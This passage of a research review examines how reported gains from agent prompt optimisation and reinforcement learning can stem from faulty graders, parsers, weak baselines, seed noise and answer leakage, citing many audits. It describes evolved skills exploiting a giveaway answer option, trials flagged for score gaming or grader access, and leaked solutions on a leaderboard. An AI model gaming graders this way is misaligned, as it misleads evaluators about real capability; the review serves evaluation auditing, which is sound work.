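The one-rule test would not have revealed this. Adding a one-sentence rule that told the agent to choose the option recovered between 0% and 51% of the gain, because the models often ignored it. With the rule, GPT-5.4 nano chose the option on only 4% of the questions where that option was correct. The evolved skill gave a reason for the choice and repeated the instruction, and the models followed that instruction much more often. So a gain can depend on a fault in the benchmark even when a one-sentence rule doesn't reproduce the gain.

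In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), a separate team, Jin, Du and colleagues, found the same weakness with a skill from another optimiser. They tested it on 124 questions with the small model Qwen3.5-9B. Accuracy rose from 11.2% to 71.5% on the 53 questions with the option and fell from 52.7% to 43.7% on the other 71. Overall accuracy therefore rose by about 21 percentage points, even though it fell on the larger group of questions. With Anthropic's Sonnet 5, the skill raised the score by 6.6 points where the option appeared and lowered it by 4.9 elsewhere, so the two effects nearly cancelled out in the average.

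A benchmark with a repaired grader may still not measure what its name suggests. After Zeng and colleagues graded SearchQA by meaning, they removed the search results from the questions and tested the models again. GPT-5.4 nano's score fell only from 84.2% to 81.9%, and the other two models scored slightly higher without the search results. The models already knew most of the answers, so even a real gain on this benchmark would be weak evidence that an agent had become better at using what it retrieves.

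### Gains that survived

HotpotQA had both a faulty grader and a real improvement. Its questions require facts from more than one article, and the exact-match grader rejected correct answers that were worded differently. With GPT-5.4 nano, the GEPA prompt raised the score by 23.3 pp under the released grader and 5.8 pp under the repaired one, so about a quarter of the gain remained. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the gain was 6.7 pp before the repair and 5.5 pp after, so most of it remained. When Zeng and colleagues ran GEPA again under the repaired grader, they traced the improvement to retrieval, because the share of necessary articles that the agent found rose by about 10 pp.

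The Luna result exposes a weakness in the one-rule test. A rule that only told the model to give the shortest possible answer gained 12.6 pp under the released grader, 188% of the artifact's gain. But the artifact's gain mostly survived better grading, and the rule didn't mention retrieval, so the two can't have worked in the same way. Matching a gain with a simpler change shows that the change can raise the score as much under that evaluator, but the auditor still has to find out what the original change did.

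On HoVer, where the agent gathers articles to check a claim, Zeng and colleagues found no fault. The GEPA artifact gained 7.8 to 13.2 pp through better search strategies. For two models, one sentence recovered only about 40% of the gain, which suggests that several instructions contributed. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a one-sentence rule to name the specific entities whose pages were still missing recovered 91%. A single sentence also produced most of a real improvement on PUPA.

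The largest gains unrelated to scoring were on ALFWorld, where the environment checks whether the agent has completed the household goal, so there is no answer format to misread. Two methods that rewrite the scaffold, Meta-Harness and AHE, raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 66.8% to 97.1% and 98.5% respectively, and GPT-5.6 Luna from 70.5% to 86.9% and 94.1%. The main cause was the baseline's two-step history, described in the previous section. Lengthening it alone gained 29 pp in one run. An agent that forgets which cupboards it has opened will fail at many kinds of household task, so a longer memory helps with nearly every kind.

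This gain passes the repair test, although most of it came from removing a handicap in the baseline. The benefit also depended on the model. Neither method improved GPT-5.4 nano's scores, which stayed at about 50%.

### Running the search again with the repaired grader

Zeng and colleagues ran the methods again on several benchmarks, using the repaired evaluation from the start. Rescoring the old artifacts cannot show whether agent evolution works, because the search developed them under a faulty grader. The search may have found an easy format rule and missed real improvements that it would otherwise have been able to find.

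On OfficeQA and SpreadsheetBench, GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite gained at most 1.9 pp, except that SkillOpt-Lite gained 5.8 pp with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on SpreadsheetBench by avoiding spreadsheet functions that LibreOffice does not support. The three scaffold-rewriting methods gained at most 9 pp on these two benchmarks, and one of them, HarnessLens, returned its starting scaffold unchanged in 47 of 71 runs. HotpotQA was the only other benchmark where a prompt method found a clear improvement. GEPA gained 3.5 to 8.9 pp there, depending on the model, while SkillOpt-Lite found no significant gain.

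SpreadsheetBench also shows why the searches found the format rule so reliably. Under the faulty grader, writing values added about 30 pp to the validation score, or 11 or 12 of the 39 tasks. After the repair, it added about 6 pp, or two or three tasks, which is hard to distinguish from the noise that Zeng and colleagues had measured. Half of the 12 new artifacts still contained the rule, but only two made the agent write values.

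The repair was incomplete on LiveMathematicianBench. An optimiser needs a full set of questions to learn from, so Zeng and colleagues kept the suspicious option and added it as a wrong answer to other questions until it was correct only half the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered these questions correctly about 34% of the time, so always choosing the option was still more accurate, and the searches learned to choose it. DeepSeek gained 5.2 pp with GEPA and 3.8 pp with SkillOpt-Lite on the full set, all of it on questions with the option. On the questions without it, no combination of model and method improved significantly.

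### How much depends on the choice of repair

Zeng and colleagues wrote each rule after reading the artifacts and the benchmark's scoring code. The rules therefore show that one sentence is enough to produce most of a gain, but not that the gain required that sentence or that the rest of the artifact has no value. Hindsight matters less in the repair test, where the same corrected grader scores the old and new versions and the researchers don't have to guess which instruction mattered.

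The repair test has a different weakness: a lenient grader can make a real gain look smaller. Two of the three tested models also served as judges, and they may have been lenient toward their own answers. Suppose a repaired grader accepts every correct answer and a share f of the wrong ones. A true improvement of Δ then appears as (1 − f)Δ. If the judges accepted one wrong answer in five, a real gain of 21 pp would shrink to about 17. On DocVQA, the gain for GPT-5.4 nano, which was not a judge, fell from 21.0 to −0.2 pp, far more than general leniency of that kind could explain.

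Leniency that differs between the two versions would be harder to rule out. On SearchQA, the judges accepted hedged answers, such as a name followed by a second description in brackets. An agent told to give the shortest answer sometimes kept the wrong part, and the one-sentence rule lowered nano's repaired score by 2.0 pp. If the judges are more lenient with long answers, they will favour the old agent, which could hide a real gain of a few points but is unlikely to explain the 20-point loss.

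Only DocVQA, HotpotQA and SearchQA used these judges. Across the other 14 pairs, the median gain still falls from about 28 pp to less than 1 pp, so the main result does not depend on grading by a language model.

Jin and colleagues compared scaffolds on SQuAD, where the agent answers a question about a short passage, and on a version of HotpotQA that supplies the articles. Averaged over four models and four skill conditions, moving from the plainest scaffold to the best one raised the official score by 44.3 percentage points on SQuAD and 48.2 on HotpotQA. When they regraded 115,200 saved outputs and credited every response of up to 100 tokens that contained the reference answer, the gains fell to 2.1 and 0.0 points. Under the plainest scaffold, 93% of the SQuAD responses had already contained a correct answer, usually inside a longer phrase.

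But when Jin and colleagues required the response to be no more than three times as long as the reference answer, the gains were still 38.3 and 44.6 pp. The gain measured on the same outputs therefore depends on how much extra text a correct answer may contain. To check the lenient rule, they read 30 random responses per benchmark that it had changed from wrong to right. They estimate that the change was correct for 92 to 97% of these responses on SQuAD and 94 to 95% on HotpotQA. The rule therefore slightly overstates the role of format, but the large drop is still mostly right for measuring whether the agent knew the answer. If a program has to read the answer, the strict figure may be the relevant one.

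A large gain can remain after regrading. On Amazon SOP, a benchmark of workplace procedures, better scaffolds had raised scores by 48.0 pp, and 46.3 pp remained when Jin and colleagues regraded the answers ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and layout. They judged about half of the gain to be clearly substantive, for example because agents no longer submitted an answer before collecting the necessary information. Up to 40% of the gain might reflect agents learning which fields the answer should have.

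*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a smaller comparison of GEPA with SkillOpt, provides similar evidence. It examined a GEPA gain on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 item by item and found that the gain came mainly from completing answers and matching the expected format. In six cases, the scorer had rejected a baseline answer because of its form, although it was mathematically equivalent to the reference. There was little sign of better mathematics, but the gain was not entirely a grading error, because completing an answer is a real improvement.

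Testing a prompt on a model it was not written for may also understate what it can do. The prompts released with GEPA came from searches with GPT-4.1 mini, and Zeng and colleagues tested them on three other models. In a similar transfer tested by Jin and colleagues, a skill that an optimiser had built with Qwen3.5-9B lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HotpotQA from 62.0% to 13.6%, because the model filled the answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts. A correct answer was present in 74.1% of its responses with the skill and 76.8% without it, so the loss, like the gains on SQuAD, was mostly in how answers were presented. The repeated searches by Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem because the same model developed and used each artifact, but they covered only some of the benchmarks.

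The audit is also a recent preprint, and several of its repaired test sets are small. With 60 questions on LiveMathematicianBench, the uncertainty is about ±5 pp, which could hide a modest improvement but not one of 27 to 37 pp. Zeng and colleagues plan to release their materials and agent records once a venue accepts the paper, so other researchers cannot yet regrade the same outputs.

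## Answers the parser could not read, and baselines scored too low

The methods in the previous section changed an agent's prompt or scaffold. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights instead, and can produce the same kind of false gain. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts many problems, a program checks each answer, and training makes the rewarded kinds of output more likely. If the program reads answers from only one place, the model gets more reward by writing its answers there, and it may keep doing so on later tests. Most of the studies below tested models that answer in a single response without tools, but the parser does the same job for an agent.

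### Reading the same outputs twice

Developers often test a mathematics-trained model on other subjects and treat a gain there as a sign of better general reasoning. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of such a gain comes from the answer format. Lyu used two parsers to score the outputs of paired released models, each pair consisting of a base model and its RLVR-trained version. One parser came from public evaluation code. Lyu wrote the other, which accepts a clearly stated answer either in ordinary text or in a "box", the typesetting command that mathematics datasets use to mark a final answer.

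On one multiple-choice question, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but a parser that reads only boxes credits only the trained model. Over 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, such a parser measured a gain of 30.6 percentage points. Lyu's parser measured 9.8 points from the same outputs. If g₁ is the gain with the public parser and g₂ the gain with Lyu's, then

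format gain = g₁ − g₂, and format share = (g₁ − g₂) / g₁.

Here the format share is 20.8/30.6, or 68%. In the earlier formula a·q, training mainly raised q, the share of correct answers that the evaluator credits.

Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public parsers and 4.0 with Lyu's parser, so format accounted for 82% of the gain measured with the public parsers. This is because the trained models boxed their answers more often. Among the outputs with answers that Lyu's parser could read, 58.3% of the trained models' outputs contained a box, compared with 26.6% of the base models'. On two mathematics benchmarks, where both the base and trained models boxed nearly every answer, the format gain was close to zero for parsers that read only boxes.

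A parser written for this purpose might itself favour one of the models. Lyu therefore had two language models each read 2,720 of the responses. Neither was given the correct answers or told which model had written each response. The format share was 77% by their readings. They found an answer in about a tenth of the responses where Lyu's parser had found none, and those answers were more often right when they came from the trained models. No person has read the responses.

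The measured gain depends heavily on the parser. One public parser that also looks for letters in the text measured a gain of only 1.0 point on the ARC-Challenge outputs. It read some base-model answers that Lyu's parser had missed, so even 9.8 points is probably too high. The largest and smallest gains that public parsers measured on the same outputs differed by a median of 15 points across all combinations of models, benchmark and prompt.

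The format share also depends on the model. For a pair with 32 billion parameters and a different training method, it was 2.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. That base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. One pair isn't enough to tell whether the size, the training method or the base model made the difference. Lyu chose the prompts and applied some parsers to benchmarks that the parsers' developers don't use them for, so the 82% is not an estimate of the error in any published result.

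Even a low format share can leave the cause of a gain unclear. In a pilot with another prompt, the share for one pair on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 31%, compared with 86% to 88% under the two main prompts. But the base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its outputs, and most of the gain measured by Lyu's parser came from stating an answer at all. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related effect, "attempt inflation", in which training turns abstentions into confident answers. On a test with five options and no penalty for mistakes, a model that had left 30% of questions blank would gain 6 points by guessing.

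### Starting models that scored too low

A baseline scored too low can by itself produce a false gain. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers. It compared each paper's score for its starting model with the score in the model's official release or in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which tested many models under the same conditions. Most of the papers had reported starting scores that were much too low. In several cases, the trained model scored below the properly tested starting model.

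Chandak and colleagues suspected that baselines scored too low because of prompts in the wrong format, weak parsers, unsuitable sampling settings and output limits that cut answers short. Fixing these problems requires no training, so a gain that only makes up for them does not show better reasoning.

One of the seven papers was *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Training with correct rewards raised the score by 28.8 points, but random rewards, which contain no information about the right answers, raised it by 21.4. The paper reported a starting score of about 49%, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. The table shows how much of each gain remains with a starting score of 64.3% and the same final scores.

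| Reward during training | Published gain | Implied final score | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 pp | about 78% | about 14 pp |
| Random | 21.4 pp | about 70% | about 6 pp |
| Format only | 16.4 pp | about 65% | about 1 pp |

The last column is only a rough guide, because it compares final scores from one evaluator with a starting score from another. A better evaluator might also have raised the final scores by 15 points, in which case the published gains would be right. To find out, somebody has to score the starting and trained models with the same evaluator, which requires the trained weights or the saved outputs. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release both.

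Hochlehnert and colleagues made this comparison for three other models that researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. The starting model scored 64.3% on MATH-500, and the three trained models scored 12 to 15 points higher, between 76.5% and 79.4%. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a substantial gain over a properly tested baseline. Given these results, a gain of about 14 points from correct rewards is believable, but one of nearly 29 points is doubtful. The developers' own instruction-tuned version of the starting model scored higher than all three, at 82.9%.

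In the second comparison, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, a gain of 37.6 points, after training on a single mathematics problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the starting model, which would reduce the gain to about 22 points if the final score stayed the same.

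Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of format themselves, using a reward for format alone as the baseline for format correction. The average score over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, and they count 7.0 of those 18.1 points as a gain beyond format. By that measure, about 61% of the gain came from format and about 39% from something else.

This split assumes that a reward for format teaches the model only format, which may be wrong. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO, a common algorithm for this kind of training, on a toy problem with two equally good actions. Training made the model favour whichever action it had already favoured at the start. If the same happens in mathematics, even a random or format-only reward could strengthen a useful problem-solving method that the model already tended to use. The 7.0 points would then understate how much its answers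 improved, although the improvement would not have come from information in the rewards.

Another result from the one-example experiments is hard to explain as learning from right answers. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Tianle Wang highlights a run that rewarded only variety in the model's output. It raised the MATH-500 score by 27.4 points without checking any answers. Better formatting or a change in how the model used its existing ability could explain the gain, but we can't tell which from the score alone.

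Later work has confirmed the main warning but has not shown that all such gains are false. Lyu describes an experiment in which Wang and Heckel (2026) trained every model, including the starting models, on the benchmark's format and type of task before comparing them. This largely removed the gap between the starting models and their fine-tuned versions. Lyu also cites Li and colleagues (2026) and Chilaka and colleagues (2026), who gave the starting and fine-tuned models prompts in the same format and found that part of the gain remained.

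### Thirty questions and one seed

Some reported gains are small enough that the choice of settings can explain them. A language model selects each word partly at random, and the random seed determines those selections. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 20 seeds each. On AIME 2024, another set of 30 competition problems, the same model's score varied by up to 15 percentage points across seeds. One more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

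Settings that papers may not mention had effects of a similar size. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, moved average scores by up to 15 points. Running the same test on different computing clusters moved one model's AIME score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds. Changing the evaluation software made no difference to one model but moved another's score from 22.2% to 17.7%.

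Open-RS is a family of small models whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics benchmarks. Over ten seeds on AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a mean of 28.7% for the starting model, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and 31.3% for the best Open-RS model, with a standard deviation of 7.7. The standard error of the difference is

√((4.8² + 7.7²) / 10) ≈ 2.9 points,

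so the measured gain of 2.6 points is well within the noise. With only one seed per model, the standard error would have been about 9 points, and a 10-point lead would mean little. Another model from the same starting point, DeepScaleR, did improve clearly, to 37.0%.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running at least ten seeds on small benchmarks and choosing the temperature separately for each model. If a team tunes the settings for its new model but keeps the defaults for the old one, it may credit the training with a gain that came from the settings.

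The random seed used in training adds variation like that between repeated searches (τ²). In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the training seed. The three versions scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The weakest failed to write the requested answer line on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Format failures can therefore vary between training runs as well as between methods.

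### A formula for self-correction gains

In self-correction, a model answers a question, reviews its own work and submits a revised answer. If the first response runs out of space before the final line, the revision gives the model another chance to write something the parser can read. The score can then rise even if the model had already worked out the right answer. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, divide the change in score into three parts:

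gain = C + R − L, where

- C, the content part, is the share of questions on which both answers are readable and a wrong one becomes right, minus the share on which both are readable and a right one becomes wrong;
- R, format recovery, is the share on which only the revised answer is readable, and it is right;
- L, format loss, is the share on which only the first answer is readable, and it was right.

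The formula is exact because the grader counts every unreadable answer as wrong. Questions on which neither answer is readable contribute nothing.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and then revises its answers. Among the questions where the parser can read both answers, revision corrects three and spoils two, so C is 1 point. On another 12 questions, the parser can read only the revised answer, and nine of these answers are right. On four others, it can read only the first answer, and three of these are right. The score rises by 1 + 9 − 3 = 7 points, but only 1 point comes from questions where the parser can read both answers.

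Chen and colleagues applied the formula to 29 combinations of model and task. In the 12 where the parser often failed to read an answer, the format parts were generally larger than the content part. Changing the prompts could reverse the apparent effect of self-correction on the same model and task. Prompts that tended to cut off the revision made self-correction look harmful. With better prompts, most of the remaining unreadable answers were first answers, so revision appeared to help. The content part stayed small with both sets of prompts.

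The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, changed the content of their answers more often and frequently made them worse. In a smaller check of two very large models, the part of the gain that came from content was exactly zero in all five combinations, although the total gain reached 27.5 points.

Some of R may be real improvement. A response that stops mid-calculation may not have reached an answer, in which case the revision did useful work. In the example above, the effect on the answers themselves would be +10 points if all nine recovered answers were new and the three lost answers had only become unreadable. It would be −2 points if the model had already found those nine answers and its revisions had actually spoiled the other three.

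To narrow this uncertainty, Chen and colleagues took a model's existing reasoning and forced the model to finish it with a readable answer. Across 14 combinations, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total gain and the content part. Most of the gap therefore depended on whether the parser could read the answer. But the forced ending was a new request to the model, so the test does not show exactly what the model would have answered without it.

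### Errors that researchers caught in their own scoring

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, studied whether a wrong answer earlier in a conversation misleads a model. In a small synthetic test, the parser scored 154 of 400 answers as correct without a wrong hint and none of 400 with one. The 38.5-point gap looked like the effect they were studying. When they read the responses, they found that every one marked wrong contained the right answer followed by a citation marker. The prompt had asked for the marker, but the parser treated it as part of the answer. After they deleted the markers, the same parser scored all 800 responses as correct.

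The hint changed how often the model added a citation, but not how often it answered correctly. As a result, the parser failed more often in one condition than in the other, and its average error rate would have been a poor estimate of the error in this comparison. Pagadala and colleagues kept the original labels and published the corrected scores beside them.

In the Greek study, a scoring fault gave the fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 percentage points. The prompt asked for a final line stating the chosen letter, but the scorer took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response. If a model chose B and then explained why D was wrong, the scorer recorded D. This penalised models that wrote longer explanations. The effect disappeared when the scorer checked the requested line first.

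The size of the effect did not make Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspicious. They say they believed the result and wrote it up before withdrawing it, and that their false findings survived review because they matched expectations. The effect was 18 standard errors from zero, which ruled out chance but not a faulty scorer.

They found other faults in different ways:

- All 12 fine-tuned versions seemed to have lost about 3.0 points on commonsense questions. When the researchers asked 300 of the questions again and requested only a letter, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points.
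- The scorer read the Greek number 114.200, which means 114,200, as a little over 114. They noticed this only when they re-read the code in order to use it as a training reward. It affected five of 1,100 answers.
- A new test of an old model found that the requested answer line was missing from 1.1% of responses, compared with 24% before. They rescored the old outputs and got 24.1%, so the scorer had not changed. A default setting had turned off the model's reasoning in the new test.

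The last case shows why saved outputs are useful. If rescoring them reproduces the old result, the fault is probably in how the model produced the new responses. If it doesn't, the parser or grader is the first place to look.

A scaffold can also change the answer format without the evaluator's knowledge. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and with three scaffolds. One scaffold, map-reduce, divides a prompt among several separate model calls, called workers, and combines their answers. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. Gringras suspected that it had changed the form of the questions and examined what the workers received. Of 150 prompts that entered the scaffold, 75 contained marked answer options, but at most five of the inputs at any worker position did. The workers were answering open-ended questions,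 while the final step still had to choose one of the options.

In a follow-up experiment, Gringras presented the same questions with and without answer options. Removing the options raised the score on a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by 19.6 points and lowered the score on MMLU by 9.2 points. These differences reflect the change in scoring method as well as the change in format, because a parser scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. Identifying refusals by keywords instead of with a language model judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

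A more lenient parser can't fix every unreadable response. In another experiment by Pagadala and colleagues, a search agent built on Nvidia's Nemotron finished 118 of 203 attempts without an answer that the parser could read. In 23 of them, the parser rejected the answer line because the agent had written it in bold, but another 92 responses were empty and were real failures. Accepting the bold lines raised the number of correct answers from 21 to 25 in the condition where the agent had received the decisive passage, and no comparison changed direction.

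### Whether a readable answer is part of the ability

Following a requested format is a useful ability, especially when other software has to read the answer, so one can reasonably object to dismissing gains from it. That objection is weaker when the parser enforces an unstated rule. In the citation marker case, the parser penalised the model for following the prompt. Lyu also found a format share of 86% when the prompt did not request a format, although the default system message for two of the four pairs did ask for a box. When the prompt itself requested a box, the share was 79%, and that format gain came from following an instruction better rather than knowing the subject better.

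Reporting format and content separately takes both points into account. The next table does this for one of the Greek models, using figures from Kirouane and Petrocheilos. The middle column gives the usual score for all responses, and the last column gives the score for only those responses that contained the requested answer line.

| Subject | All responses, before → after fine-tuning | Responses with the requested line, before → after |
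|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 92.9% → 83.3% | 96.0% → 95.8% |
| Commonsense | 82.4% → 75.8% | 82.8% → 78.8% |
| Logic | 42.6% → 37.3% | 42.7% → 39.5% |

Among responses with the requested line, most of the loss in commonsense and logic remains, while the loss in mathematics, the largest by the usual scores, nearly disappears. The last column has its own bias, because a model may omit the line more often on questions that are difficult for it. A lenient parser that reads every response avoids that bias but may mistake other text for the model's answer. The table describes a single training run, so it can't show that the recipe would cause the same losses again.

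Kirouane and Petrocheilos then used reinforcement learning to fix the format. The share of responses without the requested line fell from 24% to 2.5%, while a control run with random rewards showed no similar improvement. They could describe this as a real gain in following instructions because they had measured format separately from accuracy.

Comparing two agents requires the strict score, the score from a second parser that reads both agents' stated answers, and the share of outputs that each parser could read. Lyu recommends measuring that share on the base model before training begins. A low share is an early warning that a new format could raise the score. None of this requires another training run, and a laptop is enough to rescore saved outputs.

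Nobody knows how often published gains contain such errors. Case reports can't be used to estimate a rate, because they come from researchers who looked for a fault, found one and chose to describe it. The seven papers that Chandak and colleagues examined were popular and made surprising claims, and Lyu's four main pairs came from one family of releases. Lyu also surveyed 18 recent releases, which reported 17 results on multiple-choice tests outside the training domain. A parser read the answers from generated text for 13 of these results, one result came from the model's probabilities, and three had no stated method. Most of the results were therefore exposed to this kind of error, but estimating the error rate would require a random sample of published gains and their saved outputs.

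## Inspecting tasks and graders for given-away answers and faulty tests

Rescoring saved outputs, as in the previous section, reveals only the faults that affected those outputs. An auditor can also read the benchmark's task texts, prompts, tests and reference solutions. This requires no new runs of the agent and can happen before anybody reports a gain.

### Guessing the right answer from its wording

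Some benchmarks offer a true and a false answer to each question and ask the model to pick the true one. If the true answers tend to be shorter, a model can beat chance by picking the shorter answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, tested 14 benchmarks for such cues. They described each answer by six surface features: the number of negation words, whether the first word is a negation, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, the average word length, and the share of words that are distinct.

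They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier that uses the six numbers to score how likely an answer is to be correct. Its input does not include the question. To avoid testing it on answers it had been trained on, they split the questions into five parts, trained it on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had used every part as the test. They kept both answers to a question in the same part.

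Their main measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The correct answer has the higher score in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Always predicting the more common label can raise a classifier's accuracy, but not its AUC.

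| Benchmark | AUC | Main cue |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | 0.973 | Invented answers average 11.2 words, right ones 2.3 |
| MedHallu | 0.821 | Several; length alone gives 0.710 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.715 | Negation; 0.592 without the negation features |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | Almost none |
| PIQA | 0.509 | Almost none |

Such cues can carry over when one benchmark reuses another's examples. HaluBench took 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval QA, and the classifier reaches 0.971 on those. Gains on both benchmarks are therefore not independent evidence that a model has improved.

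A high AUC does not by itself show that the cue does harm. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and the truthful reply to a misconception is often a denial, so some negation is to be expected. To test for harm, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new questions on similar topics with the pattern reversed, so that the false answers had the negation, hedging and length that usually go with true ones. A second model and then the researchers checked which answers were true. The six-feature classifier got every question wrong. The researchers also trained truth classifiers on the internal representations of language models. One built on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7% on the reversed questions after training on all of TruthfulQA, and 45.0% after training on a cleaned version. The two versions of the classifier scored about the same on another 131 generated questions whose wording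 nobody had manipulated. Training on the full benchmark had apparently taught the classifier to rely on the wording.

The cleaned version keeps 476 of the 790 questions. Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly removed the question whose answers most reinforced the pattern and refitted the classifier, until the AUC was close to chance, at 0.528.

A low AUC does not show that a benchmark is free of given-away answers, because the classifier uses only six features. Namjoo and colleagues cite a language model that reached 83% on TruthfulQA after training on the answers alone, compared with 68.9% for their classifier, although the language model may have known some of the facts. None of the six features was designed to detect a telltale phrase like the one in LiveMathematicianBench's giveaway option.

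The classifier can also help check a particular gain by dividing the test questions into those whose wording points to the right answer and those whose wording points to the wrong one. If the gain appears only in the first group, it probably comes from the wording.

### Information that reached the wrong arm

Many evaluations compare two arms, one with a new feature and one without it. If the arm without the feature receives the answer some other way, a useful feature can look worthless.

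In *Self-Reflective APIs*, Canedo and Chethan (2026) studied agents that send requests to a recipe service and must correct any it rejects. In one arm, the agent received a generic error message, and in another, a diagnosis in plain English, for example that coconut milk is not traditional in French cuisine. In the treatment arm, it received the diagnosis and a machine-readable suggestion with the exact change to make. In an early version of the experiment, the plain-English arm did about as well as the treatment arm.

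Canedo and Chethan traced this to two leaks. The plain-English messages had contained the fix itself, such as the required brand of flour or the exact amount. The task prompts had also contained success criteria written as notes for the experimenter, and some of these named the right replacement ingredient. That leak reached all the arms. After removing both, the two researchers ran ten tasks three times per arm and model:

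| Model | Generic error | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and suggested fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7% | 46.7% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The suggested fix now added 36.7 and 40.0 percentage points for the two Claude models. The 13.3-point gain for GPT-4o mini was not statistically significant.

Canedo and Chethan attribute the gap to the structure of the suggestions, but the comparison cannot show this. After the audit, only the treatment arm receives the fix, so the arms differ in information as well as format. They acknowledge that the suggestions hold "information very close to the answer key". The arms tied earlier, when both had the fix but only one had it in structured form. This hints that the information matters more than the format, but the evidence is weak because the prompts were leaking at the same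 time. A fourth arm given the same fix in an ordinary sentence would show whether the structure causes the gap.

Canedo and Chethan noticed the leak in the prompts only because removing the other leak had not widened the gap as expected. Researchers who search for faults until they get the result they expect will tend to find the faults that work against that result and miss those that favour it. A routine check avoids this. Canedo and Chethan's script lists the known fixes from the service's own validation code, adds some likely paraphrases, searches for them in all the task text that the model will see, and reports an error if it finds one. It can run before each experiment, regardless of the previous result.

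SkillsBench has the same two-arm design. It gives coding agents 87 tasks with and without "skills", folders of instructions and scripts written for the task, and reports that skills raise the pass rate by an average of 16.6 points. Zhang and Long (2026) examined its code and public records in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* The benchmark's maintainers had reviewed 2,333 trials and marked 58 for abnormal skill loading or for skills leaking into trials that should have had none, and another seven for suspected score gaming or access to the grader.

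These counts limit how much such leakage could have distorted the results of the reviewed trials. Suppose that half of the trials had no skills, that all 58 marked trials were among them, and that each passed only because of a leaked skill. The no-skill score would then be about 5 points too high, and the measured benefit of skills about 5 points too low. The actual error is probably much smaller. Zhang and Long could not match the marked trials to the ones they analysed, so they give no contamination rate for their own sample.

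They also report that the "no skills" baseline in one scaffold, OpenHands, did include some skills. Of the six no-skill trials the maintainers had inspected there, four listed 48 built-in skills in the opening prompt. These were general skills and contained no answers.

Leakage into the new arm creates a false gain. USACO is a set of 307 programming problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, and one agent for it on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard retrieves stored material and adds it to the prompt. *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* describes a retrieval fault that placed full solutions in prompts, so the model received them without searching for them. The agent's leaderboard page, *USACO Episodic + Semantic*, lists 12 model configurations. A fault in a shared scaffold can raise the scores of all the models that run in it, and the resulting gain over another scaffold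 may look like a general improvement. To detect such a leak, an auditor can search the assembled prompts for long passages that also occur in the reference solutions. The auditor can then remove each problem's own entry from the memory and rerun the agent to measure how much the score depended on it.

### Tests that reject right work or pass wrong work

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug reports and similar requests from open-source Python projects. The agent edits the project's code, and hidden tests check whether it succeeded. OpenAI released this set in 2024 after engineers screened out faulty tasks from a larger benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the screening missed many faults.

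OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found material faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of implementation that the task never mentions. One test file imports a function by a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a correct solution with a different name fails.
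- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

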